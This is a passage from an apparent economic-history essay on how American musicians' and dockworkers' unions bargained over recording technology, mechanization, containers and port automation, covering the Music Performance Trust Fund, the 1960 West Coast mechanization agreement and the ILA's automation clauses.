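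The settlement of December 14, 1948 replaced the old fund with the Music Performance Trust Fund. An independent trustee would use the royalties to hire instrumental musicians, union members or not, for free concerts. The companies appointed the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the secretary of labor was to choose his successors. The attorney general and the Labor Department's chief lawyer accepted the arrangement because the trustee would not represent the union. Taft-Hartley's rule on who could benefit from a welfare fund apparently did not apply either, because the concerts were for the public. According to the fund's *MPTF Timeline*, 375 record manufacturers and 70 makers of transcriptions signed.

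The union gave up formal control of the fund but got a better rate. The new royalty ranged from 1% of the price for records under $1 to 2.5% for records over $2. On a 35-cent record it was 0.35 cents, 40% more than under the earlier contracts. Rosenbaum was satisfied with how the old fund had worked and modeled the new one on it, allocating money to the locals twice a year. Removing the money from union control probably helped the fund last, because it met the main legal objection without ending the concerts.

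### The recording musicians revolt

Musicians who made records for a living lost the most from the two bans. Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), by the session musician Jay Berliner, points out that their own union kept them from recording for a third of the 1940s, and that all the royalties then went into Petrillo's funds. The 1942 ban had been easy to hold because so few members made records and had to give anything up, but this also meant that recording musicians had few votes when the union decided who should get the money. At its conventions, hundreds of small locals, full of people who had never recorded, could outvote New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

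Petrillo then tried to extend the royalty to television. Under a 1951 agreement, producers who used union musicians on filmed shows had to pay 5% to the trust fund. Leiter, writing two years later, describes this as 5% of the income from leasing the films. The musicians interviewed for Burlingame's *For the Record* (1997) remembered it as 5% of a show's whole budget, due before the producer could hire anyone and again for every rerun. Leiter's account is closer to the event. The charge was meant to make up for lost work, but producers clearly found it too high, and most of them bought music recorded abroad, mainly in England, Germany and Mexico. By 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows used foreign recordings.

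The union also redirected its members' pay. In 1954 recording musicians won a 10% raise, their first in eight years, and all of it went to the trust fund. The next year the union diverted the $25 that a musician received when a studio sold a film to television. By one estimate this cost Los Angeles musicians $2.5 million in nine months.

Burlingame quotes a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article reporting that the previous year's $2.08 million went to 179,000 people, an average of $11.60 each. Petrillo told that year's convention that he had established a new principle, "givin' money to the non-employed." According to Burlingame, most of the recipients were dentists, merchants, machinists and others who only occasionally played an instrument.

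The Recording Musicians Association, which later took up the dissidents' cause, published Burlingame's book, and Berliner had been one of its officers. Both accounts repeat the charge that the fund served as a political slush fund to keep the small locals loyal to Petrillo. That charge is harder to establish than the inadequacy of the sums, which is a serious criticism by itself, since $11.60 a year could not replace anyone's job.

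The union still had a reasonable case for taking the royalty from the musicians who made the records. They earned good wages from a product that took work from other musicians, and the union argued that unemployed musicians had a better claim to any further income. This argument would have justified a fund for displaced musicians, but it was a poor reason to pay machinists who played music at weekends.

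The revolt began in Los Angeles in February 1956, when about 2,800 members of the local met to remove its president and replace him with Cecil Read, a leading studio trumpeter. In June the union's convention upheld the expulsion of Read and his closest supporters. Over the next year the dissidents filed four lawsuits seeking more than $15 million. The suits effectively stopped royalty payments into the trust fund, and the parties eventually settled for about $3.5 million.

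In March 1958, while the union was on strike against the Hollywood studios, Read's group formed a rival, the Musicians Guild of America. Petrillo announced his retirement in May, and in July the studios' musicians voted 580 to 484 for the Guild to represent them. The Guild dropped the 5% charge, and in return the studios promised at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of each filmed television series. But the Guild also agreed to let the studios disband their permanent orchestras, which had employed about 300 people under contract. Some musicians stayed out of the Guild because they feared that employers would exploit a split, and this concession suggests that their fear was justified.

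Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, won members back by adopting much of the Guild's program. He ended the television charge, returned the diverted raises to the players and set up a pension plan. In September 1960 the studio musicians voted 473 to 408 to have the old union represent them again. A year later Kenin wrote to Read with terms for a merger. Half the record royalty would go to the musicians who had played on the records, members would vote on their own contracts, and the union would take the rebels back without penalty. The Guild accepted and dissolved.

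The half for recording musicians went into what is now the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund, and the trust fund kept the other half. The union had been able to outvote the recording musicians for over a decade, but the royalty depended on their willingness to record under union contracts. Once they showed that they could leave, the union had to share the money with them.

### What the fund pays today

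The Music Performance Trust Fund says a trustee independent of both the union and the companies still runs it. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 4,728 performances in the year to April 30, 2025, including 612 for music education, and estimates the total audience at nearly two million. The fund explained in 2023 that a union local that wants a grant normally finds a sponsor, such as a parks department, to match the grant.

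The fund gave out about $620 million between 1948 and 2023, or roughly $8 million a year. It now spends less. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2025) announced $148,000 in scholarships that September and said this was under 3% of its annual grants, which implies a total of at least $4.9 million. That is more than the $3.3 million it planned to give out in 2023. But the $2.08 million that annoyed the recording musicians in 1955 would be worth about $25 million today, so the fund is now about four-fifths smaller in real terms.

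One reason is that much of the royalty depends on sales of physical records, which people have largely stopped buying. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet*, sales of both physical records and downloads generally produce payments to the Special Payments Fund, but only physical sales also produce a payment to the trust fund. The union first won the two funds a share of the major companies' income from on-demand streaming in 2017 (American Federation of Musicians, 2017). Smaller labels pay the equivalent money into the musicians' pension fund.

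The contract also covers sales and licenses of recordings. Under a standard form from the American Federation of Musicians (2026), a company that sells or licenses a master recording to someone who will manufacture copies must get the buyer or licensee to take on the payments to both funds. In 1940, a notice on a record label could not bind the radio station that bought the disc. The union has since attached an obligation to the recording through contracts between companies.

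The current agreement was due to end on January 31, 2026, but the parties extended it to July 31, and its pay rates stay in force until they negotiate an increase. The American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), a campaign page, gave November 3 as the date for resuming talks with the major companies. The union wants musicians to have the right to refuse the use of their recordings in AI, and to be credited and paid if they agree. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports that the union is already suing over recordings that Universal and Warner licensed to two AI companies without paying the players. Houghton's *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (2026) reports the companies' position that the existing contracts were not written with this technology in mind. The union replies that the same terms have covered every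 change in format since vinyl.

### The limit on airplay that American musicians never won

Because the royalty did not limit airplay, stations could go on using records in place of musicians. In 1949, when the US had licensed more than 2,100 standard AM stations, Leiter reports that only 501 of them employed musicians steadily all year. Another 101 used musicians fairly regularly, and 49 hired them only for single engagements.

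The steady jobs went to 2,450 musicians, who earned $10.75 million in total. The first royalty fund was then spending about $1.5 million a year, so a 14% cut in staff musicians' pay would have cancelled out what musicians gained from it. Radio employment outside the networks fell further after 1949. Records may not have caused the whole drop, since the Lea Act had also made it harder for the union to insist on staff musicians, but the fund was too small to make up for a serious decline.

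In 1948 the union agreed to stop pressing the networks to make their affiliated stations hire musicians. In 1951 it still asked the broadcasters to play less recorded music and employ more staff musicians, but they refused both requests. Leiter judged that the broadcasters would rather face a strike than give way on records.

There were other ways to control airplay. The record companies could have rented out their records, as the makers of transcriptions did, instead of selling them, and kept control of how stations used them. Congress could have given performers a copyright, as Judge Hand had suggested in the Whiteman case. Leiter says the union never pursued a copyright energetically. The union wanted the money for the unemployed, but a copyright would first have belonged to the performers, who might have resented handing over the proceeds. The companies also did not want to share copyright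 income with musicians they had never employed. In 1995 Congress created a right to payment when recordings are played, but limited it to digital transmissions.

In Canada, musicians benefited from limits on airplay. The government prohibited radio stations from playing recordings in the evening. The American union admired this rule because it encouraged stations to hire live performers.

Britain had "needle time," a cap on the hours of commercial records that a broadcaster could play. It began with a 1934 case, decided the opposite way from Whiteman's, in which an English court held that a record company could stop a Bristol restaurant from playing its disc in public without permission. The companies then set up Phonographic Performance Ltd to license public playing and broadcasting. They needed Musicians' Union members in their studios, and the union used this to press for limits on airplay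 in the licenses. Leiter describes British law as giving musicians a fee whenever someone used their records, but the legal right belonged to the companies, which shared the income.

In the late 1950s the BBC was allowed to play less than 30 hours of records a week on its national radio networks. It filled the remaining time partly with its own orchestras and with studio sessions by visiting bands, later including the Beatles. This limit was more durable than the American royalty because it restricted the use of the technology itself, and a broadcaster that ignored it risked losing its license to play records. It also frustrated listeners, and from 1964 pirate stations on ships off the coast attracted large audiences by playing records all day, until Parliament outlawed them in 1967.

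Needle time continued for another two decades after the pirate radio stations, with larger allowances. In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, Britain's competition authority, recommended abolishing it, and the Broadcasting Act 1990 gave stations the right to play as many records as they liked if they paid for them.

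## West Coast dockworkers and the 1960 mechanization agreement

Unlike American musicians, who stopped work before agreeing on a price, West Coast dockworkers agreed on one without a stoppage. Over 25 years their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had built up work rules that left employers little reason to adopt labor-saving methods. In October 1960 it gave up most of those rules for $29 million in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement.

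### How dockworkers controlled the pace

The union's power came from a 1934 strike that gave longshoremen effective control of hiring. Employers and the union nominally ran each port's hiring hall together, but the longshoremen elected the dispatchers, who gave jobs first to whoever had worked least. Weir (2012), in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen*, explains that this protected the men from reprisals, because a foreman who wanted to get rid of one troublesome man had to fire the whole gang, and the hall would send that gang to another ship the next day. Boyden, in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, writes that it also made short stoppages effective, since a stoppage on a single ship could wipe out the employer's profit and no union member would replace the strikers.

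Gangs used such stoppages to set limits on the work. They refused to lift more than 2,100 pounds in one sling load, the cargo a winch hoists in or out of the hold at one time. This made the work safer and limited how hard an employer could drive a gang. They also insisted on multiple handling, which meant that when goods arrived by truck on a pallet, dockworkers had to set them down on the pier and move them to another pallet before loading them. Gangs expected eight men in each hold. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, reports that most jobs needed only two to four at a time, so four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

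These rules acted as a partial moratorium, although none of them banned a machine. A shipper gained little from stacking goods on pallets at the factory if dockworkers had to restack them at the pier, and a forklift in the hold saved no wages if the gang still had eight workers. Gangs could enforce the rules ship by ship.

Employers stood to save a great deal of labor by ending it. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* cites figures from the book *Men and Machines*. Unloading a ship of bagged sugar took 6,650 hours of labor, compared with 1,000 hours for loose sugar. Containers cut the work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

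### Why Bridges expected resistance to fail

Harry Bridges, the union's president, had resisted mechanization for years. By the late 1950s, according to Carlsson, he and his colleagues thought their guerrilla war against it would eventually lead to a showdown. They had few allies. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation, had expelled the union as Communist-dominated, and the government had spent years trying to deport Bridges to Australia.

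Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, adds an economic reason. Cargo handling had become so expensive that ships were losing the coastal trade to trucks and railroads. The union's leaders also feared that the government would impose something worse if they refused to change. In 1957 they decided informally to let employers buy out the work rules. Bridges still hoped to bargain jointly with the East Coast dockworkers' union, but he and its president failed to agree just before the 1959 negotiations.

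Boyden thinks Bridges was too pessimistic, noting that the East Coast union struck repeatedly in these years and won wages that set the pattern for the West. The objection is reasonable, because the union still had considerable leverage. Trucks could take cargo between Seattle and Los Angeles, but cargo for Asia still had to cross a dock, and in 1960 loading it still required gangs. The union's leaders used this leverage as an argument for giving up the rules. Weir recalls them telling members to do so while they could still "exact a good price."

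In 1959, employers agreed to make a first payment of $1.5 million into a fund over a year in return for permission to introduce labor-saving devices, though they could not yet reduce the size of work gangs. The two sides spent much of the next year arguing about what the employers were buying and how much it was worth.

### What the employers bought

The Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, and the union agreed on the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* in 1960. It gave employers the right to operate efficiently, change methods of work, use labor-saving devices and direct the work through their own representatives. Contract terms and working rules could no longer require them to hire "unnecessary men."

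The union kept a ban on speed-up, but the parties defined speed-up narrowly as "an onerous workload on the individual worker." Extra output from machines, better organization or the removal of old restrictions did not count as speed-up. A gang could therefore handle twice as much cargo without violating the ban, provided that no one man's load was onerous. The parties left committees and arbitrators to decide what workload was onerous.

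Under the new terms, the 2,100-pound limit applied only where the conditions, the number of men and the method were the same as when the union had negotiated it. Adding men or a machine counted as a change of method, and the employer could then order any load within safe and practical limits. Weir claims that the union did not keep even the load limit. The agreement did keep it in this restricted form, but the claim is probably close to true of practice on the docks, where, Carlsson reports, men complained in graffiti about the new "Bridges loads."

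Multiple handling ended completely. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four, with two more for unloading or four more for loading by hand. A gang loading sacks could still have eight men in the hold, but the employer no longer had to let half of them rest.

The most important change was probably in how the two sides settled disputes. If they disagreed about how many men a new method required, the men had to keep working with the employer's number until an arbitrator decided. They could stop work only over a genuine danger to health or safety, and the union pledged not to use this exception as a "gimmick." Since the old rules had come from short stoppages, the union could not easily create more under this procedure.

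In return, the employers promised that any sorting, stacking or moving of cargo on the dock would remain longshoremen's work. The promise was valuable in 1960, when most of that work took place on the dock, but it lost much of its value once other people could pack containers at inland warehouses.

### What the longshoremen received

The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $27.5 million. The $1.5 million from 1959 brought the total to $29 million. The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) reprints the two sides' joint explanation of the annual payments. They regarded $3 million of each year's $5 million as the men's "share of the machine," which would pay for early retirement, death benefits and lump sums. The other $2 million was the price of the work rules. The rules therefore cost the employers $11 million, which they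 would finish paying by 1966.

A man with 25 years' service could retire at 62 on $220 a month until his ordinary pension began at 65, or keep working and collect the same total, $7,920, when he retired. The early retirement option encouraged older men to leave, so there was more work for the rest. Deaths and retirements already removed about 4% of the workforce each year, and the two sides expected attrition to keep pace with the machines. They also promised no layoffs.

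The agreement also guaranteed 35 hours' pay a week, which was $111.65 by July 1963, but only to longshoremen and clerks who were already fully registered. The guarantee applied if hours fell because of the new methods, but not if they fell because trade declined, so in a slack year someone would have had to work out which had caused the drop. If the fund ran short, the guarantee would shrink in proportion.

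The employers could also deduct up to $13,650, roughly one day's share of the $5 million, for each day that men stopped work in breach of the agreement or a local refused to accept an arbitrator's ruling. Spread over some 16,000 registered dockworkers, this was less than a dollar each, much less than a striker lost in wages. But a stoppage by one gang could now cost members in every port money, which gave the union a reason to discipline the gang.

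The wage guarantee cost little or nothing. Trade grew quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, and $13 million was left in the fund in 1966. The union voted to share it out in bonuses of $1,200 each. The next agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee.

### What the employers saved

Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the same period, nearly seven times what it paid. Such an estimate is made by subtracting the hours the cargo actually took from the hours it would have taken at the old rate, then multiplying the difference by the hourly cost of labor.

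According to Keesling's figures for 1965, the ports handled 26.7 million tons, counting each ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton. At the 1960 rate of 1.195 hours per ton, this would have taken 31.9 million hours, but it took 24.4 million. Labor cost $5.31 an hour, so the 7.5 million hours saved were worth about $40 million. The same calculation for 1961 through 1965 and half of 1966 gives total savings of roughly $130 million, which is well below Carlsson's figure but more than four times the price.

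These savings were not all profit. The method leaves out the cost of the machines, and it assumes that without the agreement productivity would have stayed the same and shippers would have sent just as much cargo. Hourly labor costs also rose by 29% between 1960 and 1965, so employers mostly avoided an increase in the labor cost per ton, which barely fell, from $4.94 to $4.85.

In *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), a study of the agreement, the economist Paul Hartman attributed much of the early productivity gain to the end of the old rules and to changes in handling ordinary cargo, and little of it to containers. The timing of the gains in Keesling's figures supports this. Tons handled per hour rose 31% from 1960 to 1965, when containers were still uncommon, and then doubled by 1971 as they spread. Employers could at first save money by making gangs work harder, without buying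 much equipment. Air Freight News reports that in 1963 the union was demanding that employers mechanize faster.

### The men who were left out

Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, reports that the accident rate on the West Coast docks rose 20% in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. Much of the hardest work now went to "B" men, a class of longshoremen that the union and employers had begun recruiting in 1959. They paid union dues but could not vote, and they chose from the jobs left by full members, the "A" men. Casuals, whom employers hired by the day, got the jobs that remained.

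Weir, who had been a B man, thought this arrangement protected employers from stoppages. Stoppages usually started in the hold, where most of the men could now lose their jobs for a minor offense. In 1963 the union and employers expelled 82 B men from the San Francisco docks, most of them Black. Weir says they held the trials in secret and did not reveal the charges. The historian Lim records that the men fought the union and the employers in court for 17 years.

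B men and casuals received nothing from the fund, although employers paid for it out of savings that these workers had helped produce. According to the joint explanation, later recruits got no share of the money for the work rules because they had not been parties to the sale. But they would have inherited the rules if nobody had sold them. The two sides had also agreed to protect regular longshoremen by giving less work to everyone else, so casuals were meant to lose hours first when a machine reduced the work available.

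Over a third of the voters had opposed the first agreement. In 1966, 42% voted against renewing it, and the renewal lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. It passed because of San Francisco, where retired members could vote and B men could not.

### The 1971 strike

Clause 9.43 of the 1966 contract let companies employ "steady men," skilled operators who worked for one company instead of going through the hiring hall. Union officials said there would be only a few, but as containers spread, companies hired hundreds to run the new cranes. Boyden says steady men worked long hours for high pay while most of the men in the hall were down to three days a week.

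On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. They wanted to limit the use of steady men and restore a guaranteed income. They also wanted the work of packing and unpacking containers, which employers were giving to cheaper warehouse workers, many of them Teamsters. The union was partly trying to regain control it had given up in exchange for money.

The strikers had less leverage than the empty docks suggested. The union had no strike fund, so members kept loading military cargo to support themselves, which allowed the largest shipping lines to keep most of their ships sailing at a profit. Longshoremen in British Columbia, who belonged to the same union but had a separate contract, handled American cargo that shippers had diverted through Canada. In October President Nixon obtained a Taft-Hartley injunction, which sent the strikers back to work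 for 80 days. There were 230 ships in West Coast ports when the injunction expired in December, but only 47 when Bridges resumed the strike on January 17.

The strike lasted 134 days and ended in February 1972, with Congress ready to impose arbitration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* (1974) reports that the government's Pay Board, which then controlled wages, cut the first raise from 72 cents an hour to 42 cents, and longshoremen did not get the other 30 cents until 1974. An arbitrator limited steady men to 22 days a month but let companies keep them.

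Employers had also agreed to pay $1 for each long ton (2,240 pounds) of cargo in containers that workers other than longshoremen packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. This royalty, much like the musicians', was to pay for a new income guarantee. Freight forwarders who used Teamsters complained that the royalty was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from dealing with them. In May 1972 a federal judge ruled against the royalty, and in June another judge ruled against the older clause that had reserved some container work for longshoremen.

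The income guarantee survived. It promised eligible A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, with employers liable for up to $5.2 million a year. The 1960 guarantee had excluded B men and lasted less than six years. The contract still includes a pay guarantee, which makes it the strike's most durable result, although it protects incomes and does not limit the use of machines.

### From clipboards to robots

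In 2002 employers wanted to replace clipboards with bar-code scanners, satellite tracking and cameras that could read container numbers. When negotiations broke down, the employers locked out the dockworkers and closed ports along the whole coast for ten days, until President George W. Bush obtained the first Taft-Hartley injunction since 1971. The union accepted the technology on condition that any longshore work done with it would go to longshoremen on the dock. Nearly 90% of voting members approved the contract.

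The 2008 contract went much further, recognizing that robotic terminals necessarily displace "traditional longshore work and workers" (quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter*, 2019). The union accepted these terminals in exchange for the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment at most of them. A jointly appointed arbitrator later called this a huge gain for the union. The deal was useful to mechanics, but crane operators would have to retrain to benefit. The first automated terminal in Los Angeles opened in 2014, and one in Long Beach opened in 2016.

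Early in 2018 employers told the union that APM Terminals planned to automate Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The contract gave the union no right to refuse, so its local appealed to the city's harbor board against a permit the project needed. The employers called this an "end-run" around a contract members had ratified, and noted that the union had never used arbitration to challenge their right to automate. The appeal brought the dispute before elected officials and the public, but the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024) lists the terminal as automated from 2021.

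By then three of the 12 terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had some automation, and a fourth was reportedly planning it. The current contract, which runs until 2028, sets minimum crews for robotic operations and creates a job called "automation clerk" for people who handle cargo that the machines cannot. These staffing rules affect how a terminal runs, but they do not let the union keep machines out.

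Studies disagree about the effect on jobs. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at the automated terminals as at the others between 2015 and 2021. The UCLA Labor Center cites a study by the research firm Economic Roundtable, which found that automation at the first two terminals had eliminated 572 to 627 jobs, or nearly 5% of the ports' dockworkers. The two studies can both be right, because Economic Roundtable also found that the two terminals had doubled their share of the ports' containers, mostly by taking cargo from conventional terminals. Hours can grow at a terminal that gains cargo, even if each container needs less labor.

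### A fair sale or a surrender

Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director during the 1960 negotiations, later defended the agreement in a book. He wrote that most longshoremen had accepted the machines, partly because they made the work easier. According to figures from the book reported by AJOT, the number of registered West Coast dockworkers fell by 10% in the 1960s, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the East and Gulf Coasts, where the union had given up fewer of its rules, the number fell by 35%. Growing trade with Asia explains some of the difference, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that keeping the rules would have saved many jobs.

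The members who remained did very well. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024. This employers' figure includes foremen and clerks, but longshore workers alone averaged $225,000. Few other manual workers have kept so much bargaining power through 60 years of mechanization. The union still organizes the whole coast, so a strike can close its ports.

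The main objection to the agreement concerns who had the right to make it. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a San Francisco longshoreman, said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" that an earlier one had handed down. Like the job guarantees that newspaper typographers later won, the agreement protected existing workers but did little for anyone who might have joined later. According to Keesling's figures, hours worked on the West Coast docks fell by half between 1960 and 1977, while tonnage nearly tripled. The labor historian Salem Elzway told Fortune (2024), during that year's East and Gulf Coast dock strike, that the West Coast union had given up some of its control over automation more than 50 years earlier.

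The agreement compensated the men it covered fairly, though employers paid little for what they gained. The union could not have kept two men resting for every two who worked, and it obtained early retirement and a promise of no layoffs without having to strike. But it gave employers a permanent right to mechanize in exchange for payments that ended after a few years. It also gave up quick work stoppages, which would have helped later members bargain over each new machine. A smaller fund and a continuing say over how many people worked with each machine might have served those members better.

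Los Angeles and Long Beach now have more than 10,000 casual dockworkers, some of whom hope to work enough hours to join the union. They can't vote in the union and have no medical benefits, and their shifts depend on how much work the terminals have each day.

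## East and Gulf Coast dockworkers and contract limits on automation

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which organizes ports from Maine to Texas, gave up work rules gradually, unlike the West Coast union, which sold its rules all at once in 1960. The ILA agreed to shrink gangs by a few men at a time and kept other limits in contracts that last only a few years. Whenever a contract expires, the union has to win those limits again, and what it can win depends largely on whether employers fear a strike.

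### Smaller gangs in exchange for income

In 1959 the ILA agreed that New York employers could use containers freely if they paid for the work this took from its members. The two sides could not agree on a price, so they left it to arbitrators. The arbitrators' award of November 1960 is still attached to the *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents employers. The award covered containers that non-ILA workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Employers owed a higher royalty on ships with more room for containers, which threatened more jobs: 35 cents a ton on a conventional ship, 70 cents on a partly converted one, and $1 on a ship where containers had more than two hatches or more than 40% of the space.

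Gang sizes caused more trouble. A New York gang had 20 men, and employers wanted fewer. After strikes in the winter of 1962–63 and again in early 1965, the union agreed to reduce the gang to 17 by October 1967. In return, employers guaranteed eligible longshoremen 1,600 hours' pay a year from 1966, whether or not there was work. Another strike in 1968–69 raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. New York and New Jersey closed the port's register to newcomers in 1966, so attrition would reduce the number of men who could claim the guarantee.

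This guarantee was worth more than the West Coast's first one, which had covered 35 hours a week, but it too protected only men already on the docks. Employers continued to shrink the gangs under the master contract, removing two more workers in 1996 and another in 1998, though none of the three could be a driver or crane operator.

The royalty has lasted longest. Employers still pay the original $1 a ton, and the union has added other royalties since. Those from 1960 and 1977 go to dockworkers as a yearly cash supplement, unlike the musicians' royalty, which pays for free concerts. Others pay for health care, vacations and training. The royalties now total $5.60 a ton, or $56 for a container holding ten tons. But a dollar in 1960 was worth about $11 in today's money, so the combined royalties are worth about half as much per ton as the first one was in 1960. The fund remains large because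 the ports handle many more containers.

The union also can't raise the royalty everywhere. Since 2015 it has accepted 55 cents a ton on Caribbean cargo passing through most Florida and Gulf ports, instead of the $5.10 that was standard at the time. Carriers that used ILA labor were struggling to compete at the full rate.

### The 50-mile rule

The royalty compensated dockworkers for packing work they had lost, but the ILA also wanted to keep the work itself. The settlement of the 1968–69 strike included the Rules on Containers, which mainly covered containers holding goods from several shippers. Companies called consolidators usually packed these in inland warehouses, often with cheaper labor. The rules required dockworkers to pack or unpack the containers at the pier if the warehouse was within 50 miles of the port. Manufacturers could still have their own employees pack their own goods,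 and containers from farther away could pass through the port without being unpacked or repacked.

If a consolidated container from inside the 50-mile zone reached the pier, dockworkers could empty and repack it. A shipping line that let one through owed damages, which eventually reached $1,000 a container. To avoid these damages, the lines stopped supplying containers to consolidators near the ports. The consolidators complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on collective bargaining.

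Their complaint relied on the law against secondary boycotts and on a 1959 law against "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to deal with some other company. The union argued that it was preserving its members' traditional work and that any harm to the consolidators was incidental. The same defense had worked for the carpenters who refused factory-finished doors.

The board sided with the consolidators. It reasoned that dockworkers had never packed containers in inland warehouses, so they were trying to take someone else's work. In *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the board had asked the wrong question, and sent the case back. The board should have asked what dockworkers did before containers arrived and how the new technology had changed that work. Dockworkers had loaded and unloaded cargo piece by piece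 at the pier for generations, and packing a container could be the modern version of the same job.

The board then approved most of the rules but struck them down for some truckers and warehouses. It said containers had eliminated the pier work in those cases, so the union could no longer preserve it. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning too, by six votes to three, in a second case of the same name in 1985. A union would want to preserve work precisely when a machine makes it unnecessary, and the Court saw no reason for the law to protect such bargaining only when the machine had failed to eliminate the job.

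The ILA had won twice in the Supreme Court, but it still lost the rule. In 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, decided that the lines were discriminating unfairly because they treated shippers of similar goods differently depending on who had packed their containers and where. A federal appeals court upheld the commission in 1988, so shipping law prevented the employers from carrying out a bargain that labor law had allowed the union to make.

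The rules are still an appendix to the master contract, but the printed text omits Rules 1 and 2. A later paragraph still penalizes anyone who falsifies documents to evade them. In place of those two rules, the union has something closer to what Slichter called competition. Employers pay 25 cents a ton into a fund that subsidizes packing stations staffed by ILA members so that the stations can match the prices of local rivals. Any money left over goes to training.

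The 50-mile rule lasted almost two decades, though litigation interrupted it. It governed who could pack containers, which made it a stronger limit than a royalty but also gave other companies more reason to fight it. It did not stop anyone from using containers and probably did little to slow their spread.

### Three days on strike

By the 2010s the union's main concern was machines at the terminal. Its 2018 contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment until 2024. Supply Chain Dive reported at the time that the parties defined "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction." Employers could introduce partial automation if they protected workers, such as by retraining or reassigning them, according to S&P Global (2023).

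This left a large gap, because a rail-mounted gantry crane is not devoid of human interaction. The crane straddles a block of stacked containers in the yard and can do most of its lifting and sorting by itself, while a person handles the last few feet above a truck. According to Cello Square's *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks*, these cranes had been in use in Virginia since 2007 and in New York and New Jersey since 2014, and the union had failed to block them under three previous contracts.

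Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), wanted to close the gap in the next contract. In 2024 the ILA broke off talks over a gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, which it said processed trucks without ILA labor (India Seatrade News). The union said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation in any port operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

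On October 1, 2024, East and Gulf Coast dockworkers began their first coastwide strike since 1977. The strike stopped container traffic at the ports for three days and ended in a tentative wage agreement that would raise the top hourly rate by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63. *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos as Dockworkers Seal Landmark Labor* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the two sides extended the old contract to January 15, 2025, while they negotiated the remaining terms.

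The strike settled pay and left automation for later. The union could still threaten a second strike, and in December it gained an ally when President-elect Donald Trump met Daggett and publicly opposed port automation. The two sides reached a deal shortly before the January deadline. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* described it as an expansion of the existing protections. Almost 99% of voting members ratified the deal on February 25, 2025.

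### What the automation clauses allow

The two sides described their agreement differently. Daggett listed "full protections against automation" among the gains when he announced the vote in the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). USMX told its members that the contract "establishes a framework for implementing technologies." Neither side had published the terms, so most early press accounts relied on people who had seen them.

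The master contract fits the employers' description better, although the union won some firm prohibitions. Until September 30, 2030, no employer may develop a fully automated terminal or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. The definition of "fully automated" is the same one that failed to stop the yard cranes. At every port, a new and stricter clause bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

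For most other technology, the contract prescribes a procedure:

1. The employer writes to the union describing the technology, its effects and the number of workers it proposes to use. It must certify that it has not yet bought anything.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate.
3. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
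4. If the committee fails, the issues go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the ruling is binding.

The union has no veto. If both sides used all their time, the procedure would take about seven months plus the length of the hearing, and the employer couldn't order its cranes in the meantime. But the contract does not expressly allow the arbitrator to reject a technology outright, and most of the procedure concerns staffing and training.

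The terms for yard cranes are a similar compromise. Employers may install new remotely operated cranes, but an ILA operator must control the horizontal and vertical movement of the cargo. When a terminal is serving trucks and a ship at the same time, each crane must have at least one operator. When it is serving only a ship, local negotiators set the number of operators, subject to approval by both national bodies. Cranes installed before the contract can keep their existing crews.

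This staffing rule does not guarantee anyone's employment. An employer that adds ten cranes will need ten operators when the yard is busiest, but it may need fewer people elsewhere. The contract includes a general promise to "protect the Master Contract workforce" but does not fix a number of jobs or hours.

The staffing rule's cost depends on how many cranes one person could otherwise supervise. An experienced operator now earns $54 an hour, and employers pay another $19 into benefit funds. If one person could supervise four cranes, each making 15 moves an hour, the rule would require three extra operators and add about $3.65 to each move. A container usually needs at least two moves in the yard, so the rule might add $7 or $8 per container, far less than the $56 in royalties that employers already pay as compensation on a ten-ton load. It would also give dockworkers more say over how the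 machine works.

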